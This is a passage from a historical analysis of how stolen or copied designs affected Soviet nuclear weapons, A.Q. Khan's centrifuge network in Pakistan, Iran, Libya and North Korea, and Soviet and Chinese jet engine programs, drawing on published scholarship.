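Rechecking doesn't necessarily cancel the time saved, since confirming a working design is usually quicker than finding one. Bomb design may not have been what held the project up, which is a better reason to doubt that espionage sped it up. Khariton's laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, more than three years before the test, while Los Alamos had needed a little over two years. The plutonium for the first bomb wasn't ready until 1949. If Soviet designers had known from the start that plutonium required implosion, they might have finished their own design by then.

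The warning about spontaneous fission therefore probably helped the Soviets more than the drawings did. Los Alamos recognized the problem in mid-1944 and tested a bomb about a year later. If the Soviets had discovered it only when their own plutonium arrived in 1949, the same year of work would have delayed their test until 1950, and a less experienced team might have taken longer. This rough calculation is consistent with a saving of one or two years and suggests that the saving came mainly from a few facts about plutonium.

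Intelligence also reduced uncertainty. Stalin wanted to follow the American route because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, and a verified design made it safer to spend huge sums on plutonium. But the Soviets still pursued every route to a bomb, as the Americans had, so intelligence didn't spare them the cost of the alternatives. Even without spies, they would have learned the most important fact from Hiroshima, which was that a bomb could work. The Americans had not known this when they began.

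### Uranium, industry and forced labor

The biggest obstacle was uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get enough. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply. The Americans had ore that was at least 50 percent uranium, but Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005).

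Captured material helped to relieve the Soviet uranium shortage. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov told Khariton that it had saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. This find may have helped as much as the spying did, although saving a year on one reactor would not necessarily have brought the bomb forward by a year. The Soviets also recruited German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, who helped them produce uranium metal. In 1946 they discovered large uranium deposits in their occupation zone in Germany.

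Mining and construction took far more people than research did. According to official figures, the program had over 600,000 people in 1951, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and over 200,000 in construction. Gordin argues that the shortages Groves expected did slow the Soviets most, but that Groves hadn't accounted for Stalin's power to force a bomb program on a ruined economy.

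*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the theft of the implosion design also weakened the American attempt to prevent a Soviet bomb by buying up uranium. The design used plutonium, which the Soviet Union could make from its poor ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from that ore for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

Good information was evidently not enough to put Britain ahead of the Soviet Union. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with American consent and brought their tacit knowledge home. Britain also had the Smyth Report, and Fuchs himself worked for Britain until early 1950. But Britain began its own weapon project later than the Soviet Union, with far fewer resources, and didn't test a bomb until October 1952.

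The Soviet Union remained far behind the United States in the number of weapons. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Holloway puts its stockpile at about a tenth of the American one in the mid-1950s. The stolen design had helped the Soviets build their first bomb sooner, but the gap in numbers depended on mines, reactors and factories.

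### The jump in explosive power

The atomic bomb is one of the largest discontinuities on record. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump in explosive power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015) estimated about 6,000 years, because explosives had doubled in power fewer than two times in 1,100 years and the first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

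The jump in explosive power came from physics, not from espionage or American secrecy. Grace explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with nothing in between. Openness could have changed when the bomb was built and how many countries had it, but even physicists who published everything would have gone straight from TNT to a weapon thousands of times as powerful.

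In August 1949 the Soviet Union made much the same jump as the United States had made four years earlier. The Soviet jump amounted to far more than four years of progress because the American program it copied had itself just jumped ahead by thousands of years of progress. The stolen design affected when the Soviet Union made this jump.

### The surprise of 1949

The date of the Soviet test surprised American officials. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which the agency's director sent to President Truman that July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second. The director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true counting from the earliest date. A senator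 then read out the mid-1953 forecast.

The CIA's first forecast, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Later forecasts put more weight on 1953, which made them more precise but less accurate. Analysts repeated the 1953 date on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. The bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedule, since Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947.

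If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it explains roughly a quarter to a half of the CIA's error, the 46 months between the test and the agency's most probable date of mid-1953. Holloway's estimate that the test would have come in 1951 or 1952 without espionage implies a larger share, perhaps half to three-quarters. Under either estimate, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb before mid-1953 without any spies.

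The CIA's analysts relied heavily on prewar surveys of Soviet uranium and discounted better evidence. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is useful for producing uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate shows that they were still reasoning from shortages of materials. According to the note, the Soviets couldn't have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only reactors that needed heavy water.

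American secrecy made forecasts of the first Soviet bomb worse. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date. Groves, who knew how much uranium he had bought up, eventually settled on about 20 years, while many physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues said about five. Groves could not explain his estimate publicly because the purchases were secret. American officials also had little idea how much the spies had taken, and the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from them.

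The exposure of the spies then helped speed up work in the leading country, the United States. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days after he signed his statement, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Hirsch and Mathews are unsure how much the case influenced that decision, but they conclude that it definitely influenced a second order six weeks later for an all-out program.

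### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and uses an atomic bomb to start it. The design that Fuchs knew, the physicist Edward Teller's "classical Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb was supposed to ignite one end, and fusion would then spread along the cylinder. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. In 1947 his Soviet contact asked him about "the tritium bomb", a phrase that made him suspect Moscow had other sources. In 1948 he passed on information from the conference.

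But the Super didn't work. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting it would take enormous amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen. The neutrons a reactor needed to make one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, the heat would probably escape faster than the reaction could replace it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 memorandum that every important point of the 1946 program had been wrong. He argued that the Soviets would have wasted their effort if they had followed Fuchs's information.

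The hydrogen bomb design that worked came from Ulam and Teller in early 1951, after Fuchs went to prison. In this design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel, and the dense fuel then burns efficiently. Bethe thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had found the same solution by themselves.

His verdict on Fuchs needs qualifying, because Russian documents released in the 1990s show that the 1948 material also described a device for igniting the Super that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had invented in 1946. It used radiation to compress a small amount of fuel, so it contained part of the later solution. Soviet physicists seem to have missed its importance, as did most Americans at the time.

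The Soviets set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb, and only Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information. The other group included the young Andrei Sakharov, who proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. Holloway has found no evidence that intelligence played a role in the idea. The Soviet Union tested this design in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. The Super, which Zeldovich's group had studied, never became a weapon in either country. Two groups are too few to prove much, but in this case the group without the stolen information was the first to produce a design that worked.

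The United States tested a bomb of the Ulam–Teller type, called Mike, on November 1, 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons. The first comparable Soviet test, of 1.6 megatons, followed in November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have learned the design from Mike's fallout. Extreme compression produces a dense burst of neutrons, which leaves unusual heavy elements in the debris, and Bethe thought that competent physicists could have worked backward from these to the design. He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to do this and build a bomb. British scientists had told him that they got the idea this way, from Soviet debris that the Americans gave them.

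Soviet documents that came to light later count against this explanation. Holloway cites a memorandum written after Stalin's death in March 1953 whose authors weren't sure that Mike had been a fusion bomb. The Soviets collected debris from the American tests of 1954 and could tell that those bombs had used fusion, but Holloway says they didn't learn the design from it. Just before the 1955 test, Kurchatov, Khariton and two others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, but believed they probably had, judging by the size of the American explosions. Hirsch and Mathews, who wrote before these papers were available, admitted they did not know whether the Soviets had used the fallout.

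Holloway concludes that Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues found the design themselves, though not in complete isolation. Beria had left his own scientists' recommendation unanswered for months, but he began to push the hydrogen bomb forward in February 1950, as soon as he learned of Truman's public announcement. The American explosions of 1954 showed Soviet physicists that a far more powerful design than Sakharov's was possible.

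## Stolen centrifuge designs in Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied uranium centrifuge designs from a European company. Over the next three decades he used them in Pakistan and sold related drawings and machines to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Since all four countries started from similar technical information, comparing them is something like an experiment, although Khan didn't choose his customers at random or supply them all with the same things. Pakistan and North Korea had working centrifuges within about a decade, Iran took almost 20 years to run its first full group of centrifuges, and Libya never ran a plant.

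A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier atoms drift outward, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the form used in bombs. One machine separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through many machines linked in groups called cascades. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making bomb material, either this way or in a reactor, as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

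Much of the difficulty is in making thousands of machines equally well. In *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Daniel Salisbury puts the number of parts in a plant of 10,000 centrifuges at around a million, or about 100 per machine. If one part in a thousand is faulty and the faults fall at random, nearly a tenth of the machines will contain at least one bad part. Skilled machinists can keep adjusting a single centrifuge until it runs, but a plant needs reliable suppliers and staff who can work out why a machine has failed.

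### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

The European centrifuge had itself come from abroad. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped fix a mechanical problem that American engineers had failed to solve during the war. After the Soviets released him in 1956, American intelligence agents found him, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Better centrifuges followed in the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. British, West German and Dutch companies founded Urenco in 1971 to sell uranium enrichment, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts.

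Burr describes American officials' early concern that the Dutch and German programs were then under no controls, so the technology might leak or the companies might export powerful machines. Brazil had already bought a few machines.

Khan was working on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. He copied drawings and took them back to Pakistan along with lists of the companies that supplied parts. He used these and his European contacts to build the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

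The lists may have been worth as much as the drawings, because Pakistan couldn't make many of the parts itself. Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the drawings also had serious faults. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it, and his copies were incomplete, partly wrong, and left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or dimensions. Khan had seen the work firsthand, but he was a metallurgist and hadn't designed the machine.

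### What each country received

Khan later began to sell through his buying network. His first customers mostly got second-hand Pakistani machines, and some of the goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. How much of this Pakistan's government approved is disputed. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion, the nuclear analyst David Albright said that the transfers to North Korea seemed to have had official support, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

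| Country | What arrived, and when | Working enrichment | Engineers and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Drawings, supplier lists and Khan himself, mid-1970s | About six years to complete the design, so probably the early 1980s | Weak industry; bought many parts abroad |
| Iran | Drawings and parts in 1987; a later design in 1994 | Small tests in 1999 and 2002; first full cascade of 164 machines in April 2006 | Little experience at first, but a growing nuclear industry and its own buying network |
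| Libya | Deal in 1991; 20 machines and parts for 200 more by 1997; then an order for 10,000 | Never | Too few scientists and engineers; relied on foreigners |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines and measuring equipment, late 1990s to about 2000 | A plant with about 2,000 machines, which a visitor saw in November 2010 | Its own reactor, plutonium and missile industries |

Poor goods were only one reason for Iran's slow progress. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. The Acronym Institute reported that Iran told inspectors it had obtained the second, later design in 1994, but according to Montgomery, Iran couldn't test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

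North Korea moved faster. Montgomery credits it with choosing the better of Pakistan's two designs and quickly learning to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. It may also have had better teachers. According to the Washington Institute, North Korean technicians helped Pakistan develop a missile in the 1990s at Khan's laboratories, next to a centrifuge plant. Nobody has shown that they learned about centrifuges there, but they had more opportunity than anyone in Iran or Libya.

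Iraq, which turned down Khan's offer because it feared a sting, began its own secret centrifuge program in the summer of 1987, the same year that Iran received Khan's drawings. The program floundered until Iraq hired several disaffected German engineers, who helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco design. Iraq tested the machine just before the Gulf War began in January 1991, less than four years after starting the program. Iran took about 12 years to reach its first small tests with uranium. Iraq had tested only one machine and was still far from having a plant, and it had also bought German equipment, but the comparison suggests that experienced people helped more than drawings and used parts.

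### Why Libya never ran a plant

Libya bought the most complete package. Besides centrifuges, Khan's network supplied uranium gas and a nuclear weapon design, and it took over a factory in Malaysia to make parts for the 10,000 centrifuges Libya had ordered. The package also included technical data and training from a Swiss family who worked with Khan, as *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* describes.

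Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in 1984, but the Libyans declined because they didn't have the people or the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*. They changed their minds five years later. After the 1991 deal, a United Nations embargo kept the equipment in a Dubai warehouse for years, so part of the delay had nothing to do with Libya's engineers.

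Libya had 20 assembled centrifuges by 1997 but still had no working plant six years later. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, blames the Libyan state. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of its institutions in the 1970s, and it couldn't educate enough scientists and engineers. Many of those it did have didn't come to work, and the regime couldn't easily replace them. Libyan scientists had already spent the 1980s trying to build their own centrifuges, with no results.

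Libya had very little absorptive capacity, and it couldn't buy more from Khan. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. When other equipment broke, nobody could repair it. At a Soviet-built research reactor, sand clogged the cooling pipes.

Gaddafi may not have wanted a bomb badly enough, either. Montgomery suggests the program may have been partly a bargaining chip. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed thousands of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Tripoli, and Libya gave up its program two months later. With more time Libya might have assembled some of the 10,000 machines, but its record with the first 20 gives little reason to think a large plant would have worked.

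### Countries that managed without Khan

Khan's theft mattered less than it seemed to if many countries could build centrifuges unaided. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, examined centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

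About two-thirds of centrifuge programs succeeded largely on their own. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the count at 13 of 20 states in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 14 countries and 21 programs. Kemp, who interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that technology had stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. By then, precision machine tools and strong materials had become much more widely available.

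The countries that Kemp describes as succeeding without foreign help still drew partly on foreign knowledge through open publications. Jenkins points out that the information needed had long been public, and the evidence suggests that for a simple machine this was often enough.

His sample includes Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than Libya did. Building a centrifuge is also not the same as building a bomb. According to a review on ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven states that sought nuclear weapons between the 1940s and 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Only three of the ten attempts since 1970 succeeded, in 17 years on average. If technology had been the main obstacle, the later programs should have done better.

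Hymans blames bad management, which is compatible with much of what Kemp found. Kemp accepts that institutional weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that export controls can make such weaknesses worse and limit access to high-performance centrifuges. His evidence is therefore strongest for capable states that want a basic centrifuge. For weak states, it shows that the technology has become easier, but not that they can organize themselves to use it.

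### Whether outside help slowed programs down

Montgomery goes further and argues that Khan's designs delayed the countries that used them. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge. When it adopted the stolen design instead, it had to change all its enrichment plans, and its industry couldn't make the more complicated parts. Kemp estimated that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges that countries developed themselves.

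The four-year difference probably overstates the harm, because Pakistan was building a harder machine with a weaker industrial base than many of the countries in the average. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes an early American estimate that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years, and help from a more advanced country. Pakistan took two years less. The theft may have delayed Pakistan by four years or sped it up by two, depending on which benchmark fits it better, though the two benchmarks may not measure quite the same stage of the work.

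Montgomery's earlier statistical study, "Stop Helping Me", found that nuclear programs that received no assistance reached the bomb sooner than those that did. He thinks help can keep a country from developing tacit knowledge. The study appeared in *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* (Stulberg and Fuhrmann, 2013), and a reviewer of the book objected that Montgomery had counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted. The Soviets had spied on the Manhattan Project and the British had worked on it, so neither program was really unassisted.

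Weak programs are also more likely to look for help, as Montgomery acknowledges, and this could explain much of the pattern even if the help did no harm. By contrast, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who counted at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, argues that Khan's network sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

The evidence that stolen designs harmed the program that received them is stronger for Pakistan, where the stolen design replaced a specific plan, than for Iran or Libya. Libya had failed to build a centrifuge before Khan's deliveries began, so they can't have derailed a working program.

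### Which gaps closed

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to enrich uranium, which closed the gap that mattered most to their rivals, but they didn't catch up with Urenco. Urenco's early machines each did one unit of separation work a year or less, and by 2004 its best were approaching 100. In 2006 Iran was starting its first full cascade with a descendant of a design that Urenco had dropped by the mid-1970s. Iran's technology was at least 30 years behind, and the performance gap per machine had grown enormously since the theft. But a state can enrich enough uranium for a few bombs with old machines if it has enough of them.

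Enrichment also mattered less to North Korea's first bomb than Khan's role might suggest. The country's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor program. The centrifuges probably helped the country build a larger stockpile later.

Iran later developed at least ten centrifuge models and had about 19,000 machines by 2014. It has since lost much of this gain. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* reported in 2026 that the United States and Israel had struck Iran's nuclear sites twice in less than a year and killed dozens of its nuclear weapons scientists. Iran's foreign minister admitted in November 2025 that the country could no longer enrich uranium. More than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained underground, with no inspectors to account for it.

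### How far outsiders were surprised

Iran hid its centrifuge program from the public for 15 years, until a group outside government revealed it in August 2002. Outsiders suspected North Korea early but misjudged how far its work had gone. North Korea had ordered aluminum tubes whose dimensions revealed their purpose, and Montgomery thinks intelligence agencies could have made better use of this clue. In 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited one that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running.

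American and British intelligence knew much more about Libya. They had sources inside Khan's network and knew by 2000 that he was shipping centrifuge technology there. The IAEA took longer to learn the full history. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya at first told the agency that it had turned to Khan in 1995, and later admitted that contact had begun about a decade earlier. The size of Libya's order made its program look more dangerous than it was, since much of the equipment was barely unpacked.

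Copying made some of these programs easier to find. Khan's customers used the same parts and often the same suppliers, so evidence about one program helped investigators recognize the others. Knowledge of the design also helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. A country that builds a simple centrifuge from published science and local materials leaves far fewer clues, and Kemp warns that such a program would be enormously difficult to detect.

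## Jet engines copied by the Soviet Union and by China

Khan brought home drawings of a centrifuge, but a country that wants to copy an aircraft can often get a working one and take it apart. In the 1940s the Soviet Union copied an American bomber and a British jet engine within a few years of obtaining them. Starting in the 1970s, China had much more help with another British engine but still needed nearly three decades to produce its own version.

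### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The United States had refused to supply its Soviet ally with B-29s. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber within two years and to stop work on his own four-engine bomber.

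Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Much of the skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimeters, but Soviet mills rolled sheet only in metric sizes. Rounding up everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak, so the engineers chose a thickness for each panel. The finished aircraft, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1 percent more than the original. It had Soviet cannon and engines, and the engines were developed from an American one that the Soviet Union had built under license in the 1930s.

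The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, four years and eight months after the B-29. Soviet factories built about 850, and one of them dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. The Tu-4 performed about as well as the B-29, but when it entered regular service in 1949, the United States already had the much larger B-36 and was testing the jet-powered B-47.

Western observers first saw the copies at a Moscow air show in August 1947. The first three bombers to fly past could have been the interned B-29s, but a fourth aircraft, a passenger version, then showed that the Soviets were building their own.

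### The Nene and the MiG-15

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward. The first Soviet jet fighters used copies of two captured German engines, which produced about 800 and 900 kilograms of thrust. The Rolls-Royce Nene, which first ran in October 1944, produced about 2,270. In 1946 the British government, which wanted trade with Moscow, let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union the Nene and the smaller Derwent. The legal sale of 55 engines immediately gave Soviet designers access to two and a half times as much thrust per engine, and the Soviets then copied both types without a license.

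The turbine blades were one of the main obstacles. Rolls-Royce made them from Nimonic 80, a nickel alloy that stays strong when hot. Soviet chemists could find out what the alloy contained, but metallurgists still had to learn how to produce it. According to a popular story, Soviet visitors to the Rolls-Royce factory wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings. Even if they did, it can't have mattered much, because the engines that Britain delivered contained the same metal.

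The RD-45, the Soviet copy of the Nene, went into production in about 1948. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau then enlarged the combustion chambers and the turbine to make the VK-1, which produced 2,700 kilograms of thrust, 19 percent more than the Nene. But Britain was still ahead. By 1951 Rolls-Royce was delivering the Avon, which had about 2,950 kilograms of thrust and a newer type of compressor with more room for improvement.

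The MiG-15 first flew in December 1947, with an engine bought from Rolls-Royce. When it appeared over Korea on November 1, 1950, it was faster and climbed better than any fighter the United States and its allies had there. The Americans rushed in their newest fighter, the F-86, which was in combat by mid-December. In one raid in October 1951, MiGs shot down three B-29s from a small group and damaged most of the others. The US Air Force soon stopped sending B-29s into the area by day.

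The MiG-15 outclassed the US Navy's Panther in Korea, although both used versions of Britain's Nene engine. Britain had sold the Nene to the Soviets, and the American company Pratt & Whitney built it under license for the Panther, so better access to the engine doesn't explain the MiG's advantage. The MiG was faster largely because it had swept wings, which the Soviets had studied partly from captured German research.

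### What Soviet industry learned

Copying seems to have taught Soviet industry lasting skills. Building the Tu-4 required hundreds of suppliers to meet new standards, and Tupolev kept its fuselage width for the Tu-95, a long-range bomber that first flew in 1952 and is still in service. The Tu-95's engines relied less on copying than on design help from German and Austrian engineers whom the Soviets had deported in 1946.

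The Nene did not displace Soviet research for long. Alexander Mikulin's bureau was developing a different type of engine at the same time, and by 1952 its AM-3 produced about 8,750 kilograms of thrust. That was nearly twice as much as the best American engine then entering service, though the AM-3 was also much larger and heavier. The Nene gave the Soviets a good fighter engine for the few years this original work took.

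Soviet engines later fell behind in other ways. *Powering Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares the Soviet-era engines that still power most Russian fighters with American Cold War engines, especially in reliability and service life. It concludes that the Soviet-era engines can't compete with current Western ones.

### China's three decades with the Spey

China's jet engine industry began by copying the Soviet copy. In 1956 a factory in Shenyang built its first VK-1, with Soviet drawings and advisers. According to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019), Soviet help stopped abruptly in 1960, when many Chinese engineers were still in training, and for decades afterward the industry managed only modest changes to the Soviet designs.

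In 1975 China bought a license to build the Spey, a Rolls-Royce engine from the 1960s that powered British Phantom fighters. The deal included machine tools and test equipment, and 400 Chinese engineers and workers went to Britain for short training courses. But the factory in Xian agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits. Its managers thought they could take a few samples apart and copy them.

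Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled and said that a factory learns to build an engine by making it in quantity. The Chinese managers also kept the advisers out of the production halls and visited them at their hotels to ask questions, even though the managers had paid for a good chance to acquire the advisers' tacit knowledge.

The effort failed, and China made little progress until it agreed to work more closely with Rolls-Royce in the late 1990s. It certified its own version of the Spey in 2003 and began mass production later that decade. Cheung and colleagues also blame the Cultural Revolution, leaders' prioritization of missiles and nuclear weapons, and a lack of money. Over 20 years, China spent 150 million yuan on an earlier fighter engine, about 5 percent of what a comparable Western program cost. China's experience with the Spey therefore doesn't show how quickly a well-funded program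 could have copied the engine.

### The WS-10 and WS-15

China began work on a more modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s. Its designers reportedly started from the core of an American-French airliner engine that China had bought. They could also study Russian engines after Moscow, which had refused to sell China arms for decades, began large sales in the 1990s, including the Su-27 fighter and its AL-31 engine.

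China agreed to assemble 200 Su-27s under license from Russian kits. Halfway through, it revealed the J-11, a fighter that looked exactly like the Su-27, and said it had developed the aircraft itself (Lewis, 2014, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission). Russia canceled the license. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines.

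The WS-10 has since become good enough to replace Russian engines in China's most important fighters. The J-20 stealth fighter first appeared in public with Chinese engines in 2021. *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru, reported that in December 2026 China was preparing to show a carrier fighter, the J-15T, with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones.

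China designed the J-20 for the WS-15, a more powerful engine than the WS-10. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that WS-15 prototypes produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust and that the designers aimed for 40,000. The best versions of the WS-10 reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000. On December 4, 2026, the upgraded J-20As rehearsing for China's main air show still had WS-10 engines, and it was unclear how many WS-15s were in service, if any. The WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may have decided that the WS-10 is good enough.

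The WS-10's maximum thrust is close to that of the engine in the American F-22 stealth fighter, which produces about 35,000 pounds. But a fighter gets its maximum thrust from an afterburner, which sprays fuel into the exhaust and empties the tanks quickly. The F-22 can fly faster than sound without using its afterburners, and the WS-15 is supposed to let the J-20 do the same. A commentator quoted in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) says the J-20 can already do this with its present engines. That claim comes from state media, and it is hard to reconcile with China's long effort to finish the WS-15.

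The table gives approximate time lags for these machines. The milestones differ a little, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

| Leader's machine | Follower's machine | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| B-29, in service 1944 | Tu-4, in service 1949 | 5 years |
| Nene, first run 1944 | RD-45, in production about 1948 | 4 years |
| Spey for the Phantom, in service 1968 | Chinese Spey, certified 2003 | 35 years |
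| American F110 fighter engine, in service 1986 | WS-10, in regular service about 2010 | About 24 years |
| F-22's engine, in service 2005 | WS-15, service status unclear in 2026 | Roughly 20 years or more |

China's lag has shortened since the Spey, but it is still several times as long as the Soviet lag of the 1940s. Meanwhile, the engine of the newer American F-35 produces about 43,000 pounds of thrust, more than the WS-15's target.

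### Why a turbine blade is hard to copy

Gas entering the turbine of a modern engine can exceed 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. Each blade spins so fast that it pulls on its mounting with a force of several tons. Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military, called the metallurgy of fighter engines a "bottleneck" for China, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Already, but Not Yet*.

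Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and hot metal under load slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Engine makers avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal. They pour the alloy into a ceramic mold and lower the mold slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the bottom lets only one crystal through, and that crystal fills the rest of the mold. If the mold moves too fast or cools unevenly, other crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped.

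The blade is also hollow. The maker casts it around a ceramic core, then dissolves the core to leave narrow passages. Air from the compressor flows through these passages and out of tiny holes, covering the blade with a film of cooler air. A ceramic coating, a fraction of a millimeter thick, keeps out more of the heat. The coating has to stay attached to the metal through thousands of flights, even though the two materials expand at different rates.

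A rival with a sample blade can cut it open, measure the cooling passages and analyze the alloy, but it can't see how fast the maker lowered the mold during casting, how the core stayed in place or which small flaws the inspectors accepted. Errors in these steps matter because, as a rule of thumb, a blade's life halves for every 15°C that the metal runs too hot. If a slightly misshapen passage makes the blade 45°C hotter, a blade that should last 400 hours lasts an eighth as long, or 50 hours. The engine may run perfectly on its first day, so the copier finds the mistake only after long testing.

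A laboratory sample proves little about production. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reports that two Chinese institutes used a laser to build up a titanium blisk, a disk and its blades made as one piece. But an engine factory has to make thousands of such parts, all equally good.

Some of this experience is written down. Lewis writes that Western companies keep databases of design changes, production problems and test results, and that Chinese hackers got into some of them. Such records can help a copier avoid some failures. He adds that they were more useful to China because joint production with Western companies had trained people who could understand them.

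### Hackers, recruiters and Xu Yanjun

In October 2018 the US Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers, hackers and two company insiders with trying to steal the technology of an airliner engine. It said that from 2010 to 2015 they had hacked the French company developing the engine with an American partner, as well as firms that made its parts. The officers worked for the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. The insiders worked at the French company's office in Suzhou, where one of them installed malicious software. A Chinese state company was developing a similar engine at the time.

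Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same branch, tried to recruit people. In 2017 he helped arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, with his expenses paid. The engineer worked on carbon-fiber fan blades, which are lighter than metal ones and which GE's rivals had struggled to match. GE and the FBI found out, and the engineer began to work with them. Xu asked him for technical information and a list of the files on his work computer, then agreed to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018.

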